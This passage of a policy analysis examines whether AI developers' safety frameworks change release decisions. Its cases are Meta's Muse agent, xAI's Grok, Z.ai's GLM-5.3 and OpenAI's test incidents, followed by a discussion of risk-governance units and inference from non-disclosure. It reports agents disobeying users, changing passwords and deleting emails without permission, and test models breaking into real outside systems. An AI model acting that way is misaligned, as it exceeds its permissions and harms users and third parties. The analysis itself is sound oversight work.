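It is less clear how much the rating changed. Meta already had safety policies against helping with violence and crime, and would presumably have trained the model to refuse questions about weapons anyway. In its report, Meta doesn't separate the safeguards that staff added because of the rating from those they had already planned, or state whether the launch date moved. The rule may have added weeks of work, or it may have required only what the engineers were already going to do.

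### The delayed Muse was an agent

In September 2026, while the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower AI development, Zuckerberg offered Meta as an example of restraint. Meta had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security, he wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026). Muse is a personal agent that operates apps for its user, as Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) explained, though some reports, such as ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), took it for a model. The agent shares its name with Meta's Muse Spark models.

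The fullest account of the delay is The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent*. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice-president of AI products, said Meta had a version it could have released by about April. Staff spent the following months on its safety features. In tests with employees, the agent had sometimes disobeyed commands or led people to buy from fraudulent websites. Summer Yue, a researcher who may be Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk, had a similar problem in February, when an agent began deleting her emails and she had to run to her computer to stop it.

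Then, in August, a rival agent from a 14-person start-up called Instinct became popular. Zuckerberg met Wang, the Chief AI Officer, and Nat Friedman, who leads Meta's AI products. According to three unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting, Zuckerberg said Muse was ready to release despite the risks. Two of the three said Wang and Friedman knew about worrying results from recent tests, including a case in which Muse changed a user's password without permission. Meta launched Muse on 8 September. A spokesperson denied that pressure from Instinct prompted the launch.

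If this account is right, the chief executive ended the delay, although the framework gives him no role. Wang, who has the final say under the framework, was at the meeting, but the article doesn't report whether he agreed, objected or was asked. The sources are anonymous and Meta disputes the motive, so the account is better evidence of who made the decision than of why.

Meta could reasonably reply that the framework is about catastrophes and that a changed password isn't one. That would explain why Zuckerberg described the delay as part of the company's "day-to-day work" and didn't mention the framework. But the framework also describes a risk review for every launch at the company, which should have covered the agent. Neither Zuckerberg's post nor the spokesperson's statement gives that review's findings. An agent that ignores its user's commands is also relevant to loss of control, even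 if the damage is small, because the same weakness in a more capable agent could do more harm.

The months of extra work didn't prevent problems after the launch. More than 10 million people had downloaded Muse by mid-November, when Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described Meta employees' internal complaints. One employee received two bank balances that apparently belonged to somebody else. Another got a reminder about a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she said she had never given Muse access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse had permission to read notifications by default on Android phones. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta called the failures isolated incidents.

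### The test that reached a real company

On 5 August 2026 Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's online service during a cybersecurity test. Irregular, an independent firm that tests models for Meta, had misconfigured the test environment, which gave the model internet access. Meta's statement did not name the model or the company it attacked, as Hamit (2026) noted in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*. According to Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, the model was Muse Spark 1.1. Meta had already released it in July. Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, cited a report by The Information that the model also changed something in the company's internal system.

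Irregular said that the model hadn't escaped from a sandbox or done anything sophisticated. The incident therefore adds little to what Meta had already reported about Muse Spark 1.1's hacking ability. The same kind of error in Irregular's tests had let models from Anthropic and OpenAI get into outside systems. In Anthropic's case, the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, so they treated real systems as part of the exercise.

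The case shows more about how Meta administers its framework. Meta learned of the breach from Irregular, whereas Anthropic found its own cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Meta's framework calls for harder and more realistic tests once a model does well on simple hacking challenges. A person familiar with the matter told Gold that some test environments allow limited internet access to imitate real attacks. Whoever orders these tests has to make sure a capable model can't reach real targets. Under Meta's framework, that would probably be the Director, but Meta's statement mentioned neither the Director nor the framework.

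Meta also didn't say in the statement whether it had reassessed the model or restricted access to it. It promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts, but doesn't appear to have published one yet.

### Grok

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its model card on 20 August, along with the framework that the card relied on. For six weeks, customers used the model while outsiders couldn't tell whether xAI had tested it for severe risks. The card doesn't make clear whether xAI's filters for biological and chemical questions were in place on the first day. By August 2026, xAI was publishing its card at launch, though with some safety results that it later corrected.

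Most of the public incidents involving Grok were of another kind. In May 2025 Grok began telling users on X, unprompted, about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions, and promised to publish those instructions, prevent staff from changing them without review and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI deleted posts, apologised and attributed the behaviour to a code change separate from the underlying model. It launched Grok 4 on 9 July.

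In January 2026, after users made sexualised images of real people with Grok, X limited image generation on the platform to paying subscribers and then blocked some edits of photographs of real people.

None of these incidents involved a catastrophic risk, so they don't show that xAI broke its framework. In each case, the company acted after the public had seen the failure, and its explanations concerned code and instructions, not risk owners or thresholds. The May incident is the most relevant to safety because one person was able to change a product used by millions without anyone else's approval. A similar gap in the release process would let someone skip a test.

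### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.ai is a better example of restraint, though it has no framework. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners got access first, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that other customers could already use the model through Z.ai's subscriptions and API, so the delay mainly affected people who wanted to run or modify their own copy.

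Z.ai had reason to worry. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as training continued. The model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop working exploits, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model on security tasks, so some improvement was to be expected.

Z.ai announced the length of the delay in advance, whereas a framework would have set the test results required before the company could publish the weights. Z.ai may have been willing to extend the delay, but the model card has no results from the two weeks of safety work and no information on what changed or what result would have kept the weights private. Z.ai published the weights in late August, and the card later showed over 410,000 downloads in a month.

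Even a fixed delay can help defenders. Z.ai claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them high-risk or critical, and offered to scan open-source projects for free. Maintainers who patched their software before the weights came out were better protected. But two weeks is short for an evaluation. CAISI (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, finished its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the weights came out. An evaluator that started on GLM-5.3 on the day of the announcement and also took 22 days would have finished after the weights were public.

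Z.ai kept one control in the licence. A company with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a Z.ai security review before offering the model as a hosted service, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, a company blog post. This affects a few very large cloud providers but not a small criminal group, which would be unlikely to respect a licence anyway. Z.ai also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, without the clause, and by 2 September people had downloaded it nearly five times as often as the full model. The full model's card gives no hacking scores for Flash, so it isn't clear whether Flash needed the same caution.

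Z.ai may also have been responding to the government. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, cited a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had talked to Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign users' access to their strongest models. The options under discussion went as far as a ban on releasing such models publicly. A day before Z.ai's announcement, Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argued that Beijing was moving towards free release of basic models, security review of frontier ones and domestic use only for the most sensitive. A short hold with vetted partners fits that approach. But Z.ai then published the weights for anyone to use, so if officials pressed the company, they didn't get the stricter options they had discussed.

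### Kimi

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the weight release as still to come, so the British and American institutes had examined the model's hacking ability before its weights were due. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 did not run code of the attacker's choice, the most severe outcome, in any of the 41 tasks. The strongest closed models, tested without safeguards, did so in 20 on average.

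Concordia AI reported at the end of October that Moonshot was curbing Kimi's offensive hacking abilities. If this applied to K3, it came about three months after the planned release of the weights, and Moonshot could change only the version on its own servers. If it applied to a later model, Moonshot had weakened the model before release, which is a much stronger measure. It isn't publicly known who at Moonshot made the decision, or whether the outside tests influenced it.

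### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft restricted MAI-Cyber-1-Flash to approved customers of its code-scanning system. This is sensible for a model designed to find security flaws, but it could also be an ordinary way to sell a specialised product. The model card gives no risk level, so readers can't tell whether the framework required the restriction. MAI-Thinking-1 also went to selected customers before its public preview, but companies often do this to find bugs and manage demand.

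The closest Amazon came to constraining a release was adding extra filtering and monitoring after the radiological finding on Nova 2.0 Lite. Amazon says the long gap before Ergo wasn't a safety delay. Neither company has publicly described withholding a model because of its framework, but they might not announce it if they had.

### Why "no threshold was reached" proves little

A framework commits a company to doing something burdensome if a model crosses a threshold. When no model crosses it, the company keeps that promise without doing anything. Suppose testers find Heron below every threshold. Two developers in that position would publish the same sentence and release the model on the same day, even if one had a risk officer who would have stopped the launch had it crossed a threshold and the other had a chief executive who would have ignored the result.

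An outsider learns little about whether a company obeys its framework when the company reports "no threshold reached". Suppose the outsider thinks the company is equally likely to obey its framework or ignore it. If both kinds of company report "no threshold reached" for 90% of their models, such a report leaves the probability of obedience at 50%. If companies that ignore their frameworks also test less thoroughly, and so report it for 95% of their models, the probability falls to 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.95), or about 49%. These percentages are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their exact values. If a model crossed a threshold and missed its launch date as a result, that would be strong evidence of obedience, because a company that ignores its rules would rarely let that happen.

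Most of the evidence on these developers doesn't show whether their frameworks would change a release. Amazon found both Nova models below its thresholds, and xAI reported that Grok 4.6's dangerous knowledge was also below its thresholds. Meta concluded that Muse Spark lacked the autonomy to pose loss-of-control risks, so it never had to apply the strictest part of its loss-of-control rules.

These findings still help outsiders judge the models. If a company publishes its threshold before the tests and its scores afterwards, outsiders can check whether its conclusion follows, as they can for Meta's 75% limit on simple hacking challenges. But they can't learn from this what the company would do with a worse result.

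Even when a model crosses a threshold, this is a weak test of the framework if the required response is easy to carry out. Muse Spark crossed one for biology, and Meta responded by adding safeguards, with no publicly known delay. A harder test would be a bad result when a rival is about to win the market. Meta seems to have faced something like that in August with its agent, and Zuckerberg reportedly chose to launch, but the agent's known problems were outside the risks the framework covers.

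### Records that would show the difference

Companies probably already have most of the records that would show whether a framework changed a release. The most useful would be the launch plans from before and after the risk rating. If a model's launch moved from June to July and the meeting notes cite the biology threshold as the reason, the framework changed the release. If both plans have the same dates and safeguards, it probably made no difference.

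Notes from the meeting that approved the release would show who was present, whether anyone objected and who made the final decision. For the Muse agent, they could confirm or refute the account of the August meeting, and Meta's launch review should show whether anyone recommended waiting. For GLM-5.3, the equivalent would be a document from before 14 August stating what test results Z.ai needed before publishing the weights. It would show that the delay depended on those results and not only on a set date.

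When a company sets a threshold matters as well as when it launches a model. An auditor who could see every draft of a framework could check whether staff set or changed a limit after seeing a model's score, which would resolve that suspicion about Meta's limit on harmful actions by agents.

Regulators could obtain some of these records. The EU's AI Office can request them from the code's signatories when a model poses systemic risk, but Meta hasn't signed, so the office would have to use its powers under the AI Act itself. The annual audits that Illinois plans to require could reveal more if auditors choose which launches to examine, because a company would naturally pick one where the process worked.

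Meta's promised retrospective on the Irregular case would also help if it goes beyond the technical details of the misconfiguration and explains when Meta learned of the breach, who decided what to do about Muse Spark 1.1, and whether the Director reviewed the model's cyber rating.

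## Does a framework need a dedicated unit, and what does thin evidence show?

A developer can administer a frontier safety framework without a dedicated unit, but it needs specialists who can judge the tests and somebody outside the product teams who can stop a release. OpenAI and Anthropic have well-known safety teams, yet their leaders can still override the teams' advice or rewrite the rules. The lack of such a unit at Microsoft or xAI is therefore a weak reason to distrust that company's framework. Not knowing who does the work is a stronger reason, but how much stronger depends on why the company hasn't disclosed it.

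Research hasn't settled which arrangement works best. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, reviewed each stage of managing AI risk but left out governance to keep the review manageable. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, found no high-quality study of whether the lines of defence model reduces risk in any industry, although most listed companies use it. He suggests that one difficulty is that nobody can run randomised trials on how companies organise themselves.

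### The case for a dedicated unit

Assessing a model for severe risks takes unusual skills, such as knowing which steps in making a virus novices fail at and how to draw out everything a model can do. A single team with these skills can compare several models in a row, as Amazon's testers did with the Nova models. If its members were instead spread across the security, legal and product departments, each might see a biology result once a year and have no colleague who could tell whether it was alarming.

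A dedicated unit also makes it clearer who is responsible for managing risk. Schuett argues that gaps appear when nobody is responsible for a risk, or when two teams each assume the other is handling it. AI companies may be prone to such gaps because many of their staff have roles that seem to cover risk. In practice, he writes, technical safety, ethics, policy and governance teams rarely see risk management as their job. A company could therefore employ dozens of safety researchers, none of whom think it is their job to object to a launch.

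Members of a dedicated unit may also find it easier to give bad news. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that the people who develop a model often evaluate it during training, and that they might play down a worrying result without realising it. Similarly, when a framework calls for a pause, the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that their safeguards are good enough, because pausing is very expensive. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team has the opposite incentive, since its explicit task is to show how the company's methods for making models safe could fail.

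In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) borrow a fuller version of this idea from other industries. Senior managers are responsible for particular risks and decide what to do about them. A separate executive, often called a chief risk officer, runs the risk management process and challenges the managers' decisions but doesn't make them. A central risk team supports this executive and prepares information for the board. Without such an executive, they argue, deadlines and performance targets would probably take priority over safety.

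This central team would have broader responsibilities than a preparedness unit. Schuett criticised OpenAI because its Preparedness team dealt only with catastrophic risks and nobody seemed to manage all the company's risks together.

### The case for using existing departments

In the 2022 paper, Schuett advises companies such as Google and Microsoft to extend the work of their existing risk, legal compliance and internal audit departments to AI. He warns that a separate team for AI risk could blur responsibility, because the older departments would still exist. Smaller research labs usually have no risk or audit departments, so they have to create them or give the work to particular people.

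On this view, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and ByteDance don't need a new unit, while DeepSeek and Z.ai would have to build something. xAI is harder to classify because it is a young company inside a much larger one.

Clear responsibility is therefore an argument both for and against a dedicated unit. A new unit makes responsibility clearer only if the company also specifies which decisions the surrounding departments no longer make.

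Established departments start with more authority than a new unit. Employees are used to a security chief cutting off access to a system or lawyers holding up a contract. The head of a new unit has to earn the same respect, perhaps during an argument about a launch date.

They can also draw on internal audit, which checks whether a company's risk management works and reports to the board instead of the chief executive. That reporting line matters because non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. In Schuett's account, the chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of audit tells it how far to trust that estimate.

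Auditors of a frontier safety framework could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to check whether people follow the rules or only complete the paperwork. An engineer whose manager wants to release a model despite signs of danger could also tell the auditors, who could take the case to the board. At Meta, where complaints about the framework will also go to the Chief AI Officer, this would give staff a more independent channel.

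The big technology companies probably already have internal auditors, since Schuett found that they all seemed to have an internal audit department in 2022. Yet Meta and Amazon give auditors no role in their frameworks, and Microsoft mentions them in a single phrase. Any of the three could ask its auditors to examine one launch a year without reorganising.

The evidence that internal audit helps is a little better than the evidence for lines of defence as a whole. Schuett cites a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, which found that managers of audited business units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. This finding is about perceived risk, which can fall even if actual risk does not.

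Using existing departments also has drawbacks. Risk teams at large technology companies mostly worry about business risks, such as lawsuits and bad publicity. Few people understand both auditing and AI, so a company would have to train auditors in AI or AI specialists in auditing. Executives often find informal ways to influence auditors, whatever the formal reporting lines.

Staff who monitor product teams may also not realise that they see only what those teams choose to show them. A reviewer who saw only Nova Premier's scores, for example, wouldn't have known that Amazon's content filters were running during some of the tests.

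The two arrangements are compatible because specialists can produce the evidence, executives can make the decision, and auditors can check both. Large banks are organised roughly like this, so their failures are instructive.

### Credit Suisse had the departments

In 2021 Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank, lost $5.5 billion when its client Archegos, an investment firm, collapsed. The bank's board commissioned an investigation from the law firm Paul, Weiss and published the 172-page report.

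Axios' *How Credit Suisse failed at basic risk management* (2021) reports that in August 2020 the bank calculated its potential exposure to Archegos at $530 million, more than 26 times the client's $20 million limit. The bank did nothing, although staff also knew that the data behind this figure could be up to six weeks out of date.

Credit Suisse had risk managers inside the business and a separate risk department, the two arrangements that AI developers choose between. According to a committee of the bank's directors, neither group heeded the warning signs, although some individuals raised concerns. The investigators' own summary, Paul, Weiss' *Credit Suisse publishes independent review of Archegos losses*, says the cause was not a lack of controls or systems that could spot the problem. Both groups failed, and people didn't pass the risk up to those who could act on it.

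Credit Suisse's senior management did not know about the exposure to Archegos until the collapse, according to Hetzner (2021), in *Credit Suisse report into $5.5 billion Archegos loss*. Two executives shared the job of running the business, and each believed the other was in charge of the part that dealt with Archegos, according to Euromoney's *Unpacking the report on Credit Suisse’s Archegos disaster*.

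If Heron's developer had behaved like Credit Suisse, its testers would have measured the model far above a threshold and recorded the result, and the launch would still have gone ahead. People at Credit Suisse ignored a precise numerical limit, and many frontier safety frameworks rely on words such as "acceptable", which are easier to interpret loosely. Meta's framework contradicts itself about who can approve a model, which could lead to confusion like that between the two co-heads.

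One bank's failure doesn't prove that separate risk departments are useless. The failure led to a 172-page report, but banks whose risk officers reduced a client's credit in time don't get such reports. AI developers may also have less reason than banks to listen to their risk staff, because a bank that misjudges a client loses its own money, while most victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside the company that caused it.

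### OpenAI and Anthropic have dedicated teams

OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers want to change that. But an advisory role isn't a defect in itself. Campos and colleagues would also separate the people who advise on risk from those who decide, and they rely on the board and auditors to oversee the decision-makers.

OpenAI meets part of this standard. According to Schuett, the first version of its Preparedness Framework allowed the board to overrule senior management. But the Frontier Governance Framework gives internal auditors no role in checking how OpenAI assesses its models, and doesn't commit the company to telling the public when its leaders reject the group's advice.

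Having a unit also hasn't meant that OpenAI carries out its framework fully or early. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, OpenAI described its framework as published, with "implementation in progress", while Meta claimed to be further along. These are self-assessments, and OpenAI may have been stricter with itself. OpenAI gave a more concrete answer on internal use, saying that outside evaluators finished their safety tests only after it had deployed the model broadly among its own staff.

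In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, after further incidents, it announced a wider pause covering its most capable models.

The Preparedness team evidently didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face, although that may have been the job of other staff, such as those who secure the test environments. The pauses reflect better on OpenAI's arrangements because they delayed work on its most important product, which no framework is publicly known to have done at Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or xAI. But OpenAI paused after the damage, and the pauses don't show whether the Preparedness team asked for them or executives decided on their own, as a chief executive could have done at a company without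 a dedicated unit.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must approve releases, and its Responsible Scaling Policy, as Schuett described it, also required the board to approve every update. No risk officer at Meta or Microsoft is known to have powers this strong. Yet in 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when its safeguards were inadequate. The officer's power to approve releases is a weaker check when the company can change the policy.

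A reasonable argument for the change is that if one developer stops while the others continue, the most cautious company may lose its influence and the world may be no safer. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of pausing development, but only if well-resourced competitors in several countries pause at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were unimpressed, and at least one called the weakening of such pledges a "moving goalpost". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened theirs. The reviewers did count Anthropic's commitment to outside audits as progress, and such audits provide a check that a dedicated team can't.

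In both companies, the specialists could recommend, test and in some cases approve, but the leaders kept control of the rules. Learning that Microsoft had created a preparedness unit would give an outsider good reason to have more confidence in its tests, but much weaker reason to expect it to delay a profitable model.

### Existence, competence, power and independence

An outsider who asks whether a company has a safety team usually wants to know whether the staff exist, are competent, can stop a release, and are independent of the people who want to launch. A company can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. At Credit Suisse, some people noticed the danger and raised it but evidently couldn't stop the trades. Someone on DeepSeek's committee may have the power to block a release but be unable to follow an argument about virology.

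| Evidence | Do staff exist? | Are they competent? | Can they stop a release? | Are they independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework text | Weak evidence, since a company can describe a post before filling it | No evidence, unless it sets qualifications | Shows formal powers only | Shows formal reporting lines only |
| Author lists in model reports | Strong evidence for the date of the report | Good evidence, through the authors' past work and the quality of the tests | No evidence | Some evidence, if the authors' departments appear |
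| Job advertisements | Show an intention to hire | Show the skills the company wants | Almost no evidence | Some evidence, if they name the team or manager |
| Surveys | Good evidence if the company gives names and numbers | Little evidence | Show formal powers, if the survey asks | Show formal ties, if the survey asks |
| Staff testimony | Strong evidence | Good evidence from a colleague who knows the field | The best evidence, if it describes a real dispute | The best evidence, but often one-sided |

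Framework text is easy to write, and two companies can publish nearly the same words while having very different staff to carry them out. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 contains a passage almost identical to the two sentences on governance in xAI's framework of June 2026. A reader couldn't tell from these passages that OpenAI has a Preparedness team, or that reviewers could find no meaningful safety team at xAI. OpenAI's framework is more informative elsewhere, where it lists the positions whose holders can propose changes.

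Author lists are harder to fake, because real people have put their names to particular tests. Readers can look up the authors' earlier research and judge the tests for themselves. But a list leaves out anyone who refused to sign, and it doesn't show what happened to a bad result after the authors reported it.

A company may advertise jobs because it is expanding a strong team or because it doesn't have one yet. ByteDance's ten vacancies for researchers could mean either, though the company had already moved some specialists into the new department. Advertisements also go out of date quickly, and a company can withdraw one without hiring anybody.

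The Future of Life Institute's survey asked each company for the names of its technical safety teams, what they work on and how many full-time technical staff they have. It also asked about financial and governance ties between companies and their outside evaluators. OpenAI was unusually frank about evaluators, saying that they need its approval to publish pre-launch results and that it has the final say on what appears in its system cards. But even honest survey answers describe the normal arrangement and don't show what happened in a dispute.

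Usually only staff can say what happened in a dispute. Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI is the closest example among these developers, but it gives only his side, and people who leave in anger may not be typical. A lack of complaints also proves little when an agreement forbids criticism, as the one Meta enforced did.

### How much to conclude from silence

Courts have a similar problem when someone leaves a fact unexplained. *Reconciling Bayesian Epistemology and Narration-based Approaches to Judiciary Fact-finding* (2017) counts missing evidence against a story when the evidence ought to be available if the story is true. *Modelling Competing Legal Arguments using Bayesian Model Comparison and Averaging* (2019) adds that people stay silent for different reasons. A defendant may want to avoid incriminating himself, or may not have had the time or money to prepare an answer. The paper recommends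 that whoever judges the case spell out the likely reasons for the silence and take them into account.

The useful question is how likely an AI developer with a capable team would be to stay silent about it. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

Suppose an outsider starts with a 50% estimate that a developer has a capable team for assessing severe risks. If the team exists, there is a 40% chance that the company publishes no evidence of it, because some companies see no benefit in describing their staff. If there is no such team, the chance is 90%, and the remaining 10% covers companies that exaggerate what they have.

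In a hypothetical group of 200 developers, 100 have a capable team and 100 do not. If 40 of the first hundred and 90 of the second are silent, then 40 of the 130 silent companies have a team. Silence therefore lowers the estimated chance that a company has a capable team from 50% to 40 ÷ 130, or about 31%. That is a real reduction, but it is far from proof of negligence.

Suppose next that a law requires companies to disclose such teams, and that this cuts the chance of silence from 40% to 10% for companies that have one. Among the 200 developers, 10 silent companies now have a team and 90 do not, so the estimated chance that a silent company has a team falls to 10 ÷ 100, or 10%. Silence is now much stronger evidence that a company lacks a capable team, because a company with one would have had a strong reason to disclose it.

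The public can still infer little from a company's silence about its evaluators, because California's law doesn't make developers name or count their staff and the EU Code's fuller reports go to the AI Office. An official there who received a model report that didn't mention the company's evaluators could infer more from the omission than a member of the public who found nothing about them on the company's website.

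The starting estimate also matters, so two companies that publish equally little can deserve different estimates. Microsoft has a busy red team and help from specialist firms, so an outsider might reasonably start at 80%. With the first set of numbers, silence would lower that to 64%. For a small developer with no record of safety work, the estimate might start at 20% and fall to 10%.

It is also easy to count one silence several times. xAI doesn't describe a safety team in its framework or its model cards, and it didn't return the Future of Life Institute's latest survey. If these were three independent pieces of evidence, each with the 40% and 90% figures, they would lower an estimate of 50% to about 8%. But if a single decision by the company's lawyers explained all three, the second and third would add almost nothing to the first, and the estimate should stay near 31%. The right estimate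 is probably somewhere in between, since a survey response and a model card involve different people and pressures.

The example concerns only whether a capable team exists. A company can be open about its testers but silent about who can stop a launch, as Amazon largely is. How much that silence shows has to be estimated separately.

### Other reasons for silence

A defender of a silent company could offer several innocent explanations, each of which changes the numbers differently. The outsider starts at 50% in every row of this table, and all the percentages are again invented.

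| Assumption | Chance of silence with a capable team | Chance of silence without one | Estimate after silence | Estimate after a disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40% | 90% | 31% | 86% |
| Disclosure duty | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Trade secrecy | 60% | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Lawyers' caution | 80% | 90% | 47% | 67% |
| Reader misses half of all disclosures because of language | 70% | 95% | 42% | 86% |
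| Many companies disclose for show | 40% | 50% | 44% | 55% |

Trade secrecy is a good reason to withhold some information. A detailed description of a biology test could help an attacker, and a list of experts could help a rival recruit them. Naming safety staff might also expose them to pressure from people who want a model released or stolen. But these reasons don't justify withholding everything, since a company can state, for example, that 12 people assess biological and cyber risks and that their head reports to the general counsel, without naming anyone or revealing a test.

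Legal caution can make a framework's silence about who reviews releases almost useless as evidence. Because California can fine developers for breaking their own frameworks, a careful lawyer would remove any promise that a particular officer will review a release. Companies with good teams would have nearly as much reason to do this as companies with bad ones. This caution could explain why xAI dropped auditing duties and firm limits from its framework after the state's law took effect.

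The Future of Life Institute's survey suggests that companies rarely disclose the size of their safety staff. Of the five companies that answered, only Z.ai gave a number for its technical safety staff. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose safety teams are well known, did not. If most companies with capable teams won't publish a headcount, outsiders can infer very little from the lack of one at Microsoft or xAI. They can infer more when a company withholds information that similar companies disclose, such as which team ran the tests.

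Lawyers' caution also hurts the companies. If nobody can tell a careful company from a careless one, the careful company gets no credit for what it spends on safety. It could earn that credit by showing the details to an auditor or a regulator and publishing only their conclusion.

Readers who rely on English-language sources can miss what Chinese developers disclose. Much of the detail about ByteDance's new department, including who leads it, first appeared in Chinese. If a reader misses half of all disclosures, finding no mention of a dedicated unit is weaker evidence that none exists. Searching in Chinese is an easy remedy, but a translated name can lead readers to give a company too much credit, because its "safety" department may spend its time on forbidden content or training data.

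The last row of the table is the most troublesome because it weakens the evidence from disclosures as well as from silence. In the original example, a company's description of a capable team raises the estimated probability that it has one from 50% to 86%. If half of the companies without such a team also claim to have one, the same description raises the estimate only to 55%. A law that required every company to name a risk officer could cause this, since any company can give someone the title.

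Critics of financial auditing have long worried that an organisation's reputation depends more on being seen to undergo an audit than on the audit's substance. Schuett mentions this concern and thinks the same could happen with internal audit at AI developers. Campos and colleagues warn that without independent checks, a company's risk processes can quickly become "purely performative".

When evidence is thin, disclosures that a company without a capable team would struggle to produce deserve more weight than a paragraph about oversight, which is easy to write. Amazon's report on Nova Premier, for example, took real testers to produce, although it did not say who could have stopped the release.
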